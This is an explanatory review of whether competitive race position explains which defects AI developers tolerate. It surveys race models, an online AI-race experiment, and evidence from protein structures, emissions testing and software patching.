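# Does competitive position explain which defects AI developers tolerate?

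## What race models predict and what would test them

AI developers are the companies that train and release large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Every model they release has faults. A chatbot may state falsehoods with confidence, help a user commit a crime, or have dangerous abilities its developer never measured, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers know about many of these faults, and many publish some of them in a system card (or model card), a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that accompanies its release. With each new model, they decide whether to release it as it is or hold it back to fix it. A common account in economics and AI governance holds that developers are in a race, which leads each of them to give up some safety for speed. This account rests largely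 on mathematical models that predict which developers will give up the most. Those predictions are hard to test against real companies, because companies have other reasons for tolerating a fault.

A month before Christmas, engineers at an electric kettle manufacturer know that the water gauge on their new kettle reads a little high, and they have decided not to test whether the base overheats after hours of use. Both are *defects*, which for AI means known faults in a model or its safeguards, including untested dangerous capabilities. A company *tolerates* a defect when it releases a product, or keeps it on sale, despite a fault that it knows of or chose not to test for. *Hazard* is the harm a defect could cause, counting both its likelihood and its severity. The gauge's hazard is tiny, while the base could possibly cause a house fire. *Race position* is where a company stands relative to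 its rivals in capability or market share. A *leader* is at the front, a *follower* is behind, and the *margin* is the distance between a company and its nearest rival, which for AI developers is measured in months or in points on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). If the manufacturer ships the kettle with the bad gauge, the reason could be that a rival's kettle reaches the shops next week, or that a bad gauge hurts nobody. The decision about the gauge doesn't show which reason mattered, but the decision about the base can help, since a company that attends to hazard would test the base whatever its rival does.

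### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Much of the later theory starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

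A team without rivals would choose full safety, because it would win at any level of safety. A team *skimps* when it spends less on safety than it would without rivals. Armstrong and colleagues work out how much each team skimps by finding the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is *s* = Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is its margin over the second team. To overtake, the second team must set its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's, which leaves it with a chance of about *s* − Δ that its own AI works. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team does better by overtaking whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake.

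With enmity at 0.4 and a margin of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the second team could overtake it and get a payoff of about 0.4, against 0.3 for staying behind. The leader's safety rises with its margin, from zero when the teams are tied to 0.5 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.75 at a margin of 0.3. At a margin of 0.4 or more, the leader takes every precaution and still wins.

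If each team instead knows only its own capability, a team of capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a ceiling of 1, so weaker teams skimp more on safety. With two teams and the same enmity, a team of capability 1 chooses a safety level of 0.71 and a team of capability 0.5 chooses 0.36. With five teams, these levels drop to 0.38 and 0.19.

Adding teams also changes the overall chance of disaster, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas at an enmity of 0.4. At µ = 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. At µ = 4, capability counts for four times as much.

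| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 52% | 68% | 4% | 2% |
| Everyone's capability | 35% | 60% | 10% | 22% |

In one case, more teams make the race safer. This happens when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak among five teams than among two. But any given team that skimps on safety still skimps more with four rivals than with one. A comparison of developers covers what each company does, not just the winner, so the exception matters less for it than for a forecast of disaster.

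### Two models from 2026

Teams in the 2013 model start with a fixed capability and decide how much of it to sacrifice. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give each firm a budget to split between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. If more firms share the same industry-wide pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it comes. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains why in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026): "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out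 still suffers the catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the same critical size, and richer developers may be safer only in markets with few firms.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose only their speed, which they can adjust at every moment from a full stop to a maximum. Meanwhile, a safety threshold (the state of alignment research, say) rises at a steady pace below the firms' top speed. No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk tends to grow with the distance. In one equilibrium, both firms race forever. In another, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, tied firms race up to the threshold and then keep level with it. If they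 are a little above it they pause, and if they are far above it they keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much. A firm that is behind always races. The firm ahead may race to a distance of its own choosing and then pause until the threshold or the rival catches up. Which equilibrium can exist depends on the effective disaster rate. In one illustration, a firm's own progress adds twice as much to its profits as its rival's progress takes away, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing then requires a rate of at least 0.5 on the model's scale, and racing forever stops being an equilibrium above 1. Between those values, either can happen.

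### Rivals, margins and followers

These models describe skimping, or haste, and include nothing that corresponds exactly to a defect. A company that skimps will presumably test less, repair less and release more defects. But a developer can also tolerate a defect without skimping if nobody knows how to repair it, as with many chatbot errors.

The models come closest to agreeing that each developer skimps more on safety when it has more rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds this in a model where labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The share for capability research is 11 percent with two labs, 50 percent with three and 95 percent, the most the model allows, with four. Gan chose the parameters to produce 50 percent with three labs, so the direction of the change means more than the exact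 figures. Even the direction depends on the assumption that, at a given research share, adding a lab leaves the industry's total danger unchanged. If each new lab adds its own danger, the incentive to race peaks at three labs in Gan's example and then weakens, although total risk still rises across the cases he computed, from one lab to five. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it yields no prediction about adding rivals.

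Tests of these predictions have to use changes over time, or industries such as vehicle inspection, where many firms compete in separate local markets. Comparing AI developers at a single date cannot test the predictions, because the developers all face much the same rivals.

The models disagree more about how the size of the lead affects safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader is less safe when its lead is narrower, and a tie is the worst case. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of that set-up but add luck, so that the weaker of two states sometimes wins. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when small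 leads nearly decide the race.

Fudenberg and Koh's tied firms, by contrast, may be the most careful, since both hold back when they are tied near the threshold. The two race models disagree mostly because of timing. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose again at every moment and can see what the other is doing, so neither gains much by a sudden sprint. Fudenberg and Koh's result weakens when firms develop models in private, because a longer delay before release lets a firm build a lead before its rival can respond. Real developers see each other's released models and benchmark scores but much less of each other's internal systems, so they fall somewhere between the two set-ups. Evidence that leaders relax their safeguards as rivals draw level would support Armstrong and colleagues, while restraint among level competitors would support Fudenberg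 and Koh, provided that the danger is high enough to sustain it.

Race models disagree about whether followers take more risks than leaders. In Armstrong's version with private capabilities, weaker teams skimp more on safety. The version with public capabilities is of little use here, because its losing teams never release anything, whereas real followers sell their models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, followers always race, but their racing does no direct harm because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A follower that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. A capable follower facing a bitter rival cuts corners, and in that case the shared risk falls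 if the follower draws level, which is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's prediction about the margin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that laboratory participants who fell behind took more risk, so they seem to resemble the follower that cuts corners.

Gan's model also implies that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, is a weak version of this, because labs release them after a delay and keep some research to themselves.

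### What else could explain tolerance

If followers release AI models with more defects than leaders do, that would fit several of the race models above, but also at least four explanations that don't require a race.

Hazard is the most serious alternative explanation. A follower's model is usually less capable, so the same fault in it can do less harm. Bad advice on computer break-ins, for example, matters less from a model that is poor at them. A follower can also argue that its release carries little *marginal risk*, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the models already on the market. A company that cared only about hazard, and not about its rivals' sales, could therefore behave exactly like a follower under competitive pressure. The two explanations differ in which defects they predict a single developer will repair. A developer guided by hazard would repair the dangerous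 ones and leave the harmless ones, whereas one responding only to race pressure would neglect whichever take longest to repair.

Testing and repair also take money, computing power and skilled people, and followers may have less of all three. But in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on how crowded the market is. If followers with very large budgets are as tolerant of defects as poor followers are, lack of resources is a weak explanation.

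Regulation may also affect which defects developers tolerate. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Gan, commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. A difference between these companies and developers elsewhere might reflect such commitments, or the law in each country, more than their positions in the race. When most followers operate under one government and most leaders under another, a simple comparison of followers with leaders cannot separate the effects of regulation from those of competitive position.

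Company culture is the hardest of the four to measure. Founders differ in how dangerous they think AI is, and they hire people who agree with them. Culture also tends to change slowly, so it is a poor explanation when a company's tolerance shifts within a year of a rival catching up, unless the management changed in the same year.

### A regression and its difficulties

A regression estimates how much an outcome changes with each of several causes while holding the others fixed. The simplest one for this question is

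*T* = *a* + *b*·*P* + *c*·*H* + *k*·(*P* × *H*) + *u*

with one observation for each pair of a developer and a defect. *T* is 1 if the developer released the model despite the defect and 0 if it repaired the defect or held the model back. *P* is the developer's race position, in months behind the leader, and *H* is the hazard of that defect in that developer's model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The letter *u* stands for everything else. If followers tolerate more, *b* is positive. If developers attend to hazard, *c* is negative.

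The values below are invented to illustrate the coefficients. With *b* = 0.03, a developer six months behind is 18 percentage points more likely than the leader to release a model with a harmless defect. With *c* = −0.5, the leader is 50 percentage points less likely to tolerate the worst defect than a harmless one. The last coefficient, *k*, allows race position to matter more for some defects than for others. With *k* = −0.03, the gap between followers and the leader shrinks as defects become more hazardous and disappears for the worst ones.

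*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to include that term. It models two firms that decide whether to deploy a new AI technology early or test it first. When the technology is unlikely to be unsafe, competition pushes them to deploy too soon. At a higher probability, the problem reverses, and each firm would rather let the other try the technology on the public first. At a still higher probability, neither deploys early, with or without competition. Race pressure therefore has an effect in the model only at some levels of risk, and a study that averaged over all levels could easily miss it.

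These predictions are hard to test because only about ten companies develop AI models near the front of the field. Listing more models or defects doesn't add independent observations of race position. With ten observations, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and a true correlation of 0.4 would fall short about four times in five. Controlling for resources, regulation and culture, with one measure each, raises the threshold to about 0.75. These measures are probably also correlated with race position, since a company that is behind is often poorer and may be in another country. In that case, no statistical method can separate their effects from that of race position.

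Tolerating defects may also improve a developer's competitive position. In Armstrong's model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, so skimping on safety moves it up the ranking. A company that skips three months of testing releases three months earlier and looks more like a leader. The regression would then understate how much followers tolerate, or even show leaders as more tolerant when they skimped because they were behind. Race position is also uncertain because the public sees only released models, and a developer's best internal model may be months ahead of those.

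Most of what outsiders know about defects comes from the developers, who choose the tests, run them and decide what goes into the system card. Many also publish a *safety framework*, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. They often judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A company that tests more thoroughly finds more defects, so it can end up with a worse record than a company that tests less.

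Two developers might start with models that have the same ten defects. The leader tests for all ten, repairs six and lists the other four in its system card. The follower tests for two, repairs one and lists the other. If we count only published defects, the leader tolerates four and the follower one. If the follower chose not to test for the other eight, the definition of tolerance includes those too, so the follower tolerates nine and the leader still four. The second count is better, but it requires knowing which tests the follower decided against, and a system card that omits a test does not show whether the company never ran it or ran it and kept the result private.

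Narrower comparisons avoid some of these problems. A researcher can follow one company before and after a rival catches up, which keeps its culture and legal environment roughly constant. But models in general become more capable during that time, so hazard rises along with competitive pressure. A researcher can also compare what several developers did when their models acquired the same dangerous ability, so that hazard varies less. Tests in which outsiders put the same questions to every model reduce the dependence on system cards, but they cover only the defects that outsiders can reach.

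## A laboratory race with a safe and an unsafe option

In a laboratory, researchers can move a competitor up or down the ranking, or make its product more dangerous, to see what it does, which they cannot do with a real company. The experiment closest to an AI race is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. They varied the danger and kept the competition the same.

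### The game

The researchers paired up online participants, who each played a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an expected length of nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each. Players also earned a few points in each round:

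| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earns a player more in each round, whatever the rival does. But it also raises the risk of a setback at the end of the race, which wipes out everything the player earned in it. Only a player who wins or ties faces this risk. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

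Suppose Ann and Ben play the 60 percent version, and the race ends after five rounds.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's total steps | Ben's total steps | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

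Ben wins by half a step, with 8.4 points from the rounds and 100 from the prize. He chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so he has a 36 percent chance of losing it all, and his expected payoff is 69.4 points. Ann keeps her 6.6 points. If Ben had chosen Safe in the last round, his risk would have been 24 percent, but he and Ann would have tied and his expected payoff would have been 43.3 points.

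Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect 61.2 points each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, but only 27.2 at 60 percent and 6.8 at 90 percent. When the maximum risk is above about 13 percent, both would do better if both chose Safe, but each is still tempted to choose Unsafe in every round.

### Two null results

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered the hypothesis that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent and 55.8 percent of the time when it was 60 percent. With 241 participants in the two groups, a true difference of more than ten percentage points is unlikely, but a smaller one could exist.

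They also expected risk preferences to matter. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles did not choose Unsafe more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a larger team that includes both original researchers, reports a correlation of −0.015.

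The researchers ran the 10 percent version after the first results had departed from their predictions. Players in it chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, and the difference from each of the other versions is barely significant (*p* = 0.049 in both cases, after a correction for multiple tests). One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. Neither difference in how often players chose Unsafe is significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference. The maximum risk represents hazard in this game, so the evidence that players responded to hazard is weak.

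### The rival's last move and the lead

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They chose these analyses after seeing the null results, so the findings are exploratory. They mainly used a logistic regression, which models outcomes with two possible values, here Safe and Unsafe.

The strongest factor was the rival's last move, with a coefficient of 0.607 (*p* = 0.002). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe, an Unsafe move by the rival raises the chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 percent. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, but this effect narrowly misses significance. Its coefficient of 0.217 would raise a 50 percent chance to 55 percent.

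The finding in the paper's title is about the effect of a player's lead. The coefficient is −0.296 for each step ahead (*p* = 0.048), which would lower a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 43 percent. Without the first-round choice in the regression, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). These estimates apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The regression also estimates how the effect changes after other moves, and the table shows what those estimates imply for a player whose chance of choosing Unsafe would otherwise be 50 percent.

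| Previous round | One step ahead | One step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 43% | 57% |
| Player chose Safe, rival Unsafe | 48% | 52% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival Safe | 54% | 46% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 55% | 45% |

After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind were slightly less likely to choose it again than players who were ahead. Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, so the paper's title describes a minority of the situations they faced. For all situations combined, the regression estimates that leaders took slightly more risk, but this effect isn't significant either.

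The effect of the rival's move is more robust, but it also depends on the method. The preregistered regression accounts for each pair's general tendency to play Unsafe, and its coefficients are 0.282 for the rival's move (*p* = 0.057) and −0.286 for the lead (*p* = 0.064). Some of the apparent copying may therefore be due to some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others.

Pham and colleagues reran the main regression on the same data and got almost identical coefficients. This checks the calculation, but not whether other people would behave the same way. They also trained an algorithm to predict each choice. The rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight in its predictions, and the gap between the players carried 14 percent. Even with all the information, the algorithm's balanced accuracy was only 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

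### How players got ahead

In this game, a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, because both players move the same number of times and only Unsafe gains an extra half step. Pham and colleagues report that race winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but under these rules they could not have won without choosing it more often.

Playing Unsafe helps a player take the lead, so comparing leaders with followers partly compares people who like to play Unsafe with people who don't. Controlling for each player's first move removes some of that difference, which may be why the effect of the lead is statistically significant only with that control. Giving a head start to randomly chosen players would be a better test. The same problem arises with real companies, since a developer that skimps on safety moves up the ranking.

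The setback rule also favours Unsafe play by followers. Someone too far behind to win earns more in each round by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing. An AI company that is behind still creates risk, because a dangerous defect can hurt its users and many other people. In the experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and people may be more or less careful when others would suffer. Each player also had exactly one rival, and only the players' own choices determined how close the races were. The experiment therefore cannot show whether adding a third competitor or narrowing the margin makes people act less safely.

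### A model with four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model to explain why players might copy an unsafe rival. It extends earlier work such as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022), where developers always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe. In the short-race version of that model, if Unsafe is 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development spreads when the risk of disaster is below about 78 percent, and safe development spreads above it. Under that model, players in the 60 and 90 percent versions of the experiment should have behaved very differently.

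The newer model adds two strategies that copy the rival's previous move. *Conditionally Safe* starts with Safe, and *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* starts with Unsafe. The researchers simulate a population in which players tend to imitate those who earn more and sometimes switch strategy at random. When imitation closely follows earnings, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 percent and Conditionally Safe at 90 percent.

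Always Safe does badly at every level of risk. A player who opens with Unsafe and then copies its rival beats Always Safe by half a step, and in a five-round race at the 60 percent maximum, that player's chance of a setback is only 12 percent. At the 90 percent maximum, the loser can have a higher expected score than the winner. A Conditionally Safe player who meets an Always Unsafe one falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, but over nine rounds it can expect 16.6 points to the winner's 11.8, because a setback usually wipes out the winner's prize.

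The model also shows how unsafe play can persist among people with no taste for risk, because two copiers who both open with Unsafe never return to Safe. It fits the data less well. When imitation closely follows earnings, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99 percent at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest, whereas participants chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The best fit comes from a much noisier version, in which a player has only a 62 percent chance of imitating someone who earns 50 points more. None of the four strategies responds to the gap between the players, so the model can roughly reproduce the averages without any effect of race position. It therefore does not support the claim that falling behind makes people less safe.

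### Experiments that varied the number of rivals

Earlier experiments on tournaments did change the number of competitors. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave Norwegian students 100 points in each of 15 rounds and let them bet any part of it. A bet had a 20 percent chance of returning four times the stake, and otherwise the stake was lost. Whoever had the most points at the end of the round won a cash prize. The best strategy was to bet nothing, because most bets lose. Someone who bets nothing against three rivals who all bet wins at least 51 percent of the time, because all three bets fail that often.

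Students bet 17.8 points on average against one rival and 36.7 against three. When students with three rivals also learned how many points each round's winner had held, the average rose to 50.5. A high winning total in one round led the others to bet more in the next, which resembles the response to a rival's Unsafe move in the AI race.

This result supports the prediction that more rivals lead to more risk, but the mechanism is different. In the race models, players give up safety to improve their chance of winning, whereas these students took risks that made them less likely to win. A company with a strategy department may be less prone to that mistake, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how AI developers behave.

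*The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (2018) compared contests of two and eight players under two prize rules, which differed in how strongly the prize depended on performance. Adding rivals had different effects under the two rules.

Pham and colleagues extended the AI race to three, four and five players, using language models instead of people. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For the newer GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. These results are weak evidence about rivalry, since the points available in each round also changed with the number of players. Language models may also follow the game poorly. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

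### Close races and assigned positions

Biathlon provides a field test of whether athletes take more risk when more competitors are nearby and when the gaps are smaller. Athletes ski several laps and stop between them to shoot at targets, and skiing hard just before a stop makes them less accurate. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, studied 130 World Cup races and measured risk as speed in the last stretch before the final shooting. Athletes with one competitor up to five seconds ahead skied that stretch 0.2 standard deviations faster than athletes with nobody there, and the effect rose to about 0.5 with four competitors just ahead. A single competitor just behind made a difference of only 0.05. Athletes also sped up as the gap to the next competitor narrowed.

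Gürtler and colleagues doubt that skiers in a group go faster simply because they shelter each other from the wind. The effect was larger in the fourth lap than in the third, when tactics matter less. The results agree with Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that close races are riskier, but the extra risk is small. Skiing one standard deviation faster goes with 6 percent more missed shots, so a single competitor just ahead raises the number of misses by only about 1 percent.

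The evidence on followers conflicts. Gürtler and colleagues cite several studies in which trailing athletes switched to riskier tactics and managers of underperforming investment funds bought riskier assets. Experiments on patent races, where players pay for research and the first to finish takes the prize, suggest instead that followers invest less. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) assigned the starting positions, so players' earlier choices did not determine who started ahead. Tied players invested the most, followed by leaders and then followers. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, in which stronger competition raised investment among players who were level and lowered it among those who were behind.

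An older experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), found less of a pattern. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were still within reach, and the gap between players mostly did not affect investment in the way theory predicted.

Investing in a patent race costs money, however, whereas skimping on safety with an Unsafe move in the AI race immediately earns more points. Followers who find research too expensive may still take a shortcut that is faster and cheaper. Combining Kassab and Xie's assigned positions with the Safe and Unsafe options would test this directly, especially if a setback also made the other players lose their earnings.

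## Competition and quality in science, vehicle inspection and software patching

Race models commonly predict that each AI developer skimps more on safety when it has more rivals, but there are too few leading developers to test this. Other fields have thousands of competitors, and the number of rivals varies, for example from one protein to the next for scientists and from one street to the next for vehicle inspectors. In studies of these fields, scientists and vehicle inspectors seem to do worse work when they have more rivals, while software companies fix security flaws faster.

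### Protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which researchers use to design drugs. A team can improve its result by growing better crystals or refining its model for longer, but a rival may publish first in the meantime. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether this pressure lowers quality, using 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank. This public archive calculates or checks the same quality scores for every structure, so scientists cannot inflate their own. One score measures how much detail the X-ray data contain, and another how well the proposed shape fits data that the team set aside.

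Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they compared proteins by scientific potential. They measured potential by predicting how many citations each structure would receive, based on facts known beforehand, such as the protein's organism and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins with high potential attract more teams. About 6 percent of low-potential proteins (10th percentile) ended in a race between two teams, and the rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for high-potential ones (90th percentile). Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

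Important proteins may be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the gap by only about 10 percent, but other factors can also make a protein hard to solve. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for these groups too. The table converts Hill and Stein's regression estimates into differences between high-potential and low-potential proteins.

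| High-potential compared with low-potential proteins | University and company labs | Structural-genomics groups | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The last column is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. Quality also fell with importance in the structural-genomics groups, even though they spent longer on important proteins, which suggests that those proteins are somewhat harder. Subtracting that decline removes the effect of difficulty only if difficulty affects both kinds of lab equally. On the least important proteins, where nobody has much reason to hurry, the two kinds of lab produced structures of similar quality.

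A more direct comparison supports the theory less, because structures that ended in an observed race took about five months less than others but were almost the same quality. Hill and Stein attribute this to a poor measure of competition, since a lab that rushed for fear of a rival who never appeared is counted as having had no race. To avoid this problem, they compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to end in a race, and they estimate that this extra competition lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate assumes that competition is the only reason quality differs between human proteins and the others.

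Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists how they would handle an imaginary project. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same problem expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told that they were probably alone. The first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4 percent lower, though people may not like to admit that they would skip checks.

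Later teams recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Vehicle inspection

In New York State, private garages and car dealers test cars' emissions systems. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't offer discounts, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a regular customer's repairs bring in far more than the test fee.

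Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's neighbours within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and adjusted for each car's model, age, mileage and area. Each additional neighbour was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Since 7 percent of cars fail, a station with one extra rival passes about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail. Without neighbours, stations would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years, on top of the roughly two million they did fail. The first rival seems to have about three times the average effect.

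A difference in the rules for older and newer cars helps to show that the extra passes came from cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after further driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so erasing the codes worked better on the older cars. An extra neighbouring station was associated with a rise of 0.254 percentage points in the pass rate of the older cars and practically no change for the newer ones. The number of neighbouring stations also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.

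The study's main weakness is that stations choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that their results do not definitively establish cause and effect. As a check, they examined 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City police. These stations have no customers to lose, so their neighbours shouldn't affect them. But their pass rate was about 0.8 percentage points lower for each additional neighbour, roughly nine times the main effect and in the opposite direction. These stations were therefore not more lenient where they had more neighbours, but something other than competition must differ between crowded and quiet areas, and it could affect ordinary stations too.

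New stations resemble followers in an AI race because they have few customers and often fail, with 40% closing within a year. Each extra neighbour raised a new station's pass rate by 0.22 percentage points more than it raised an established station's. But with no neighbours, a new station's pass rate was 0.96 points lower than an established station's, so by these estimates new stations were more lenient only when they had at least five neighbours. The average station had 1.6, so newcomers can respond more strongly to competition and still be stricter than established firms in most places.

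### Security patches

When software companies learn of a security flaw in a product they have already sold, they must decide how quickly to write a patch, an update that repairs the flaw. Products from several companies often contain the same flaw. For each flaw, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, counted the affected companies that sold to the same market and those that sold to different ones. Companies released patches sooner when more of their rivals shared the flaw, and also when more companies in other markets shared it.

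Competition for customers does not explain the second result, since a company in an unrelated market cannot take customers away. A likely explanation is that the first patch reveals the flaw to attackers, which endangers every other affected company's users until they get a patch too. Rivals' patches can reveal a flaw in the same way, so part of their effect may also come from exposure rather than competition. The study covers only repairs, so it does not show whether competition leads companies to release products with more flaws.

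*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a theoretical model which suggests that competitive position affects the defects a software company tolerates. A patch costs the same to write however many people use it, so a company with a large market gains by releasing a product early and repairing it afterwards. A monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. When two companies compete, the one with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs, but it also invests more in patches. If AI developers behave in the same way, a company under competitive pressure could tolerate more defects at release but do more to fix them later. Protein scientists have less scope to release early and repair later, because repairing a poor structure usually means starting again.

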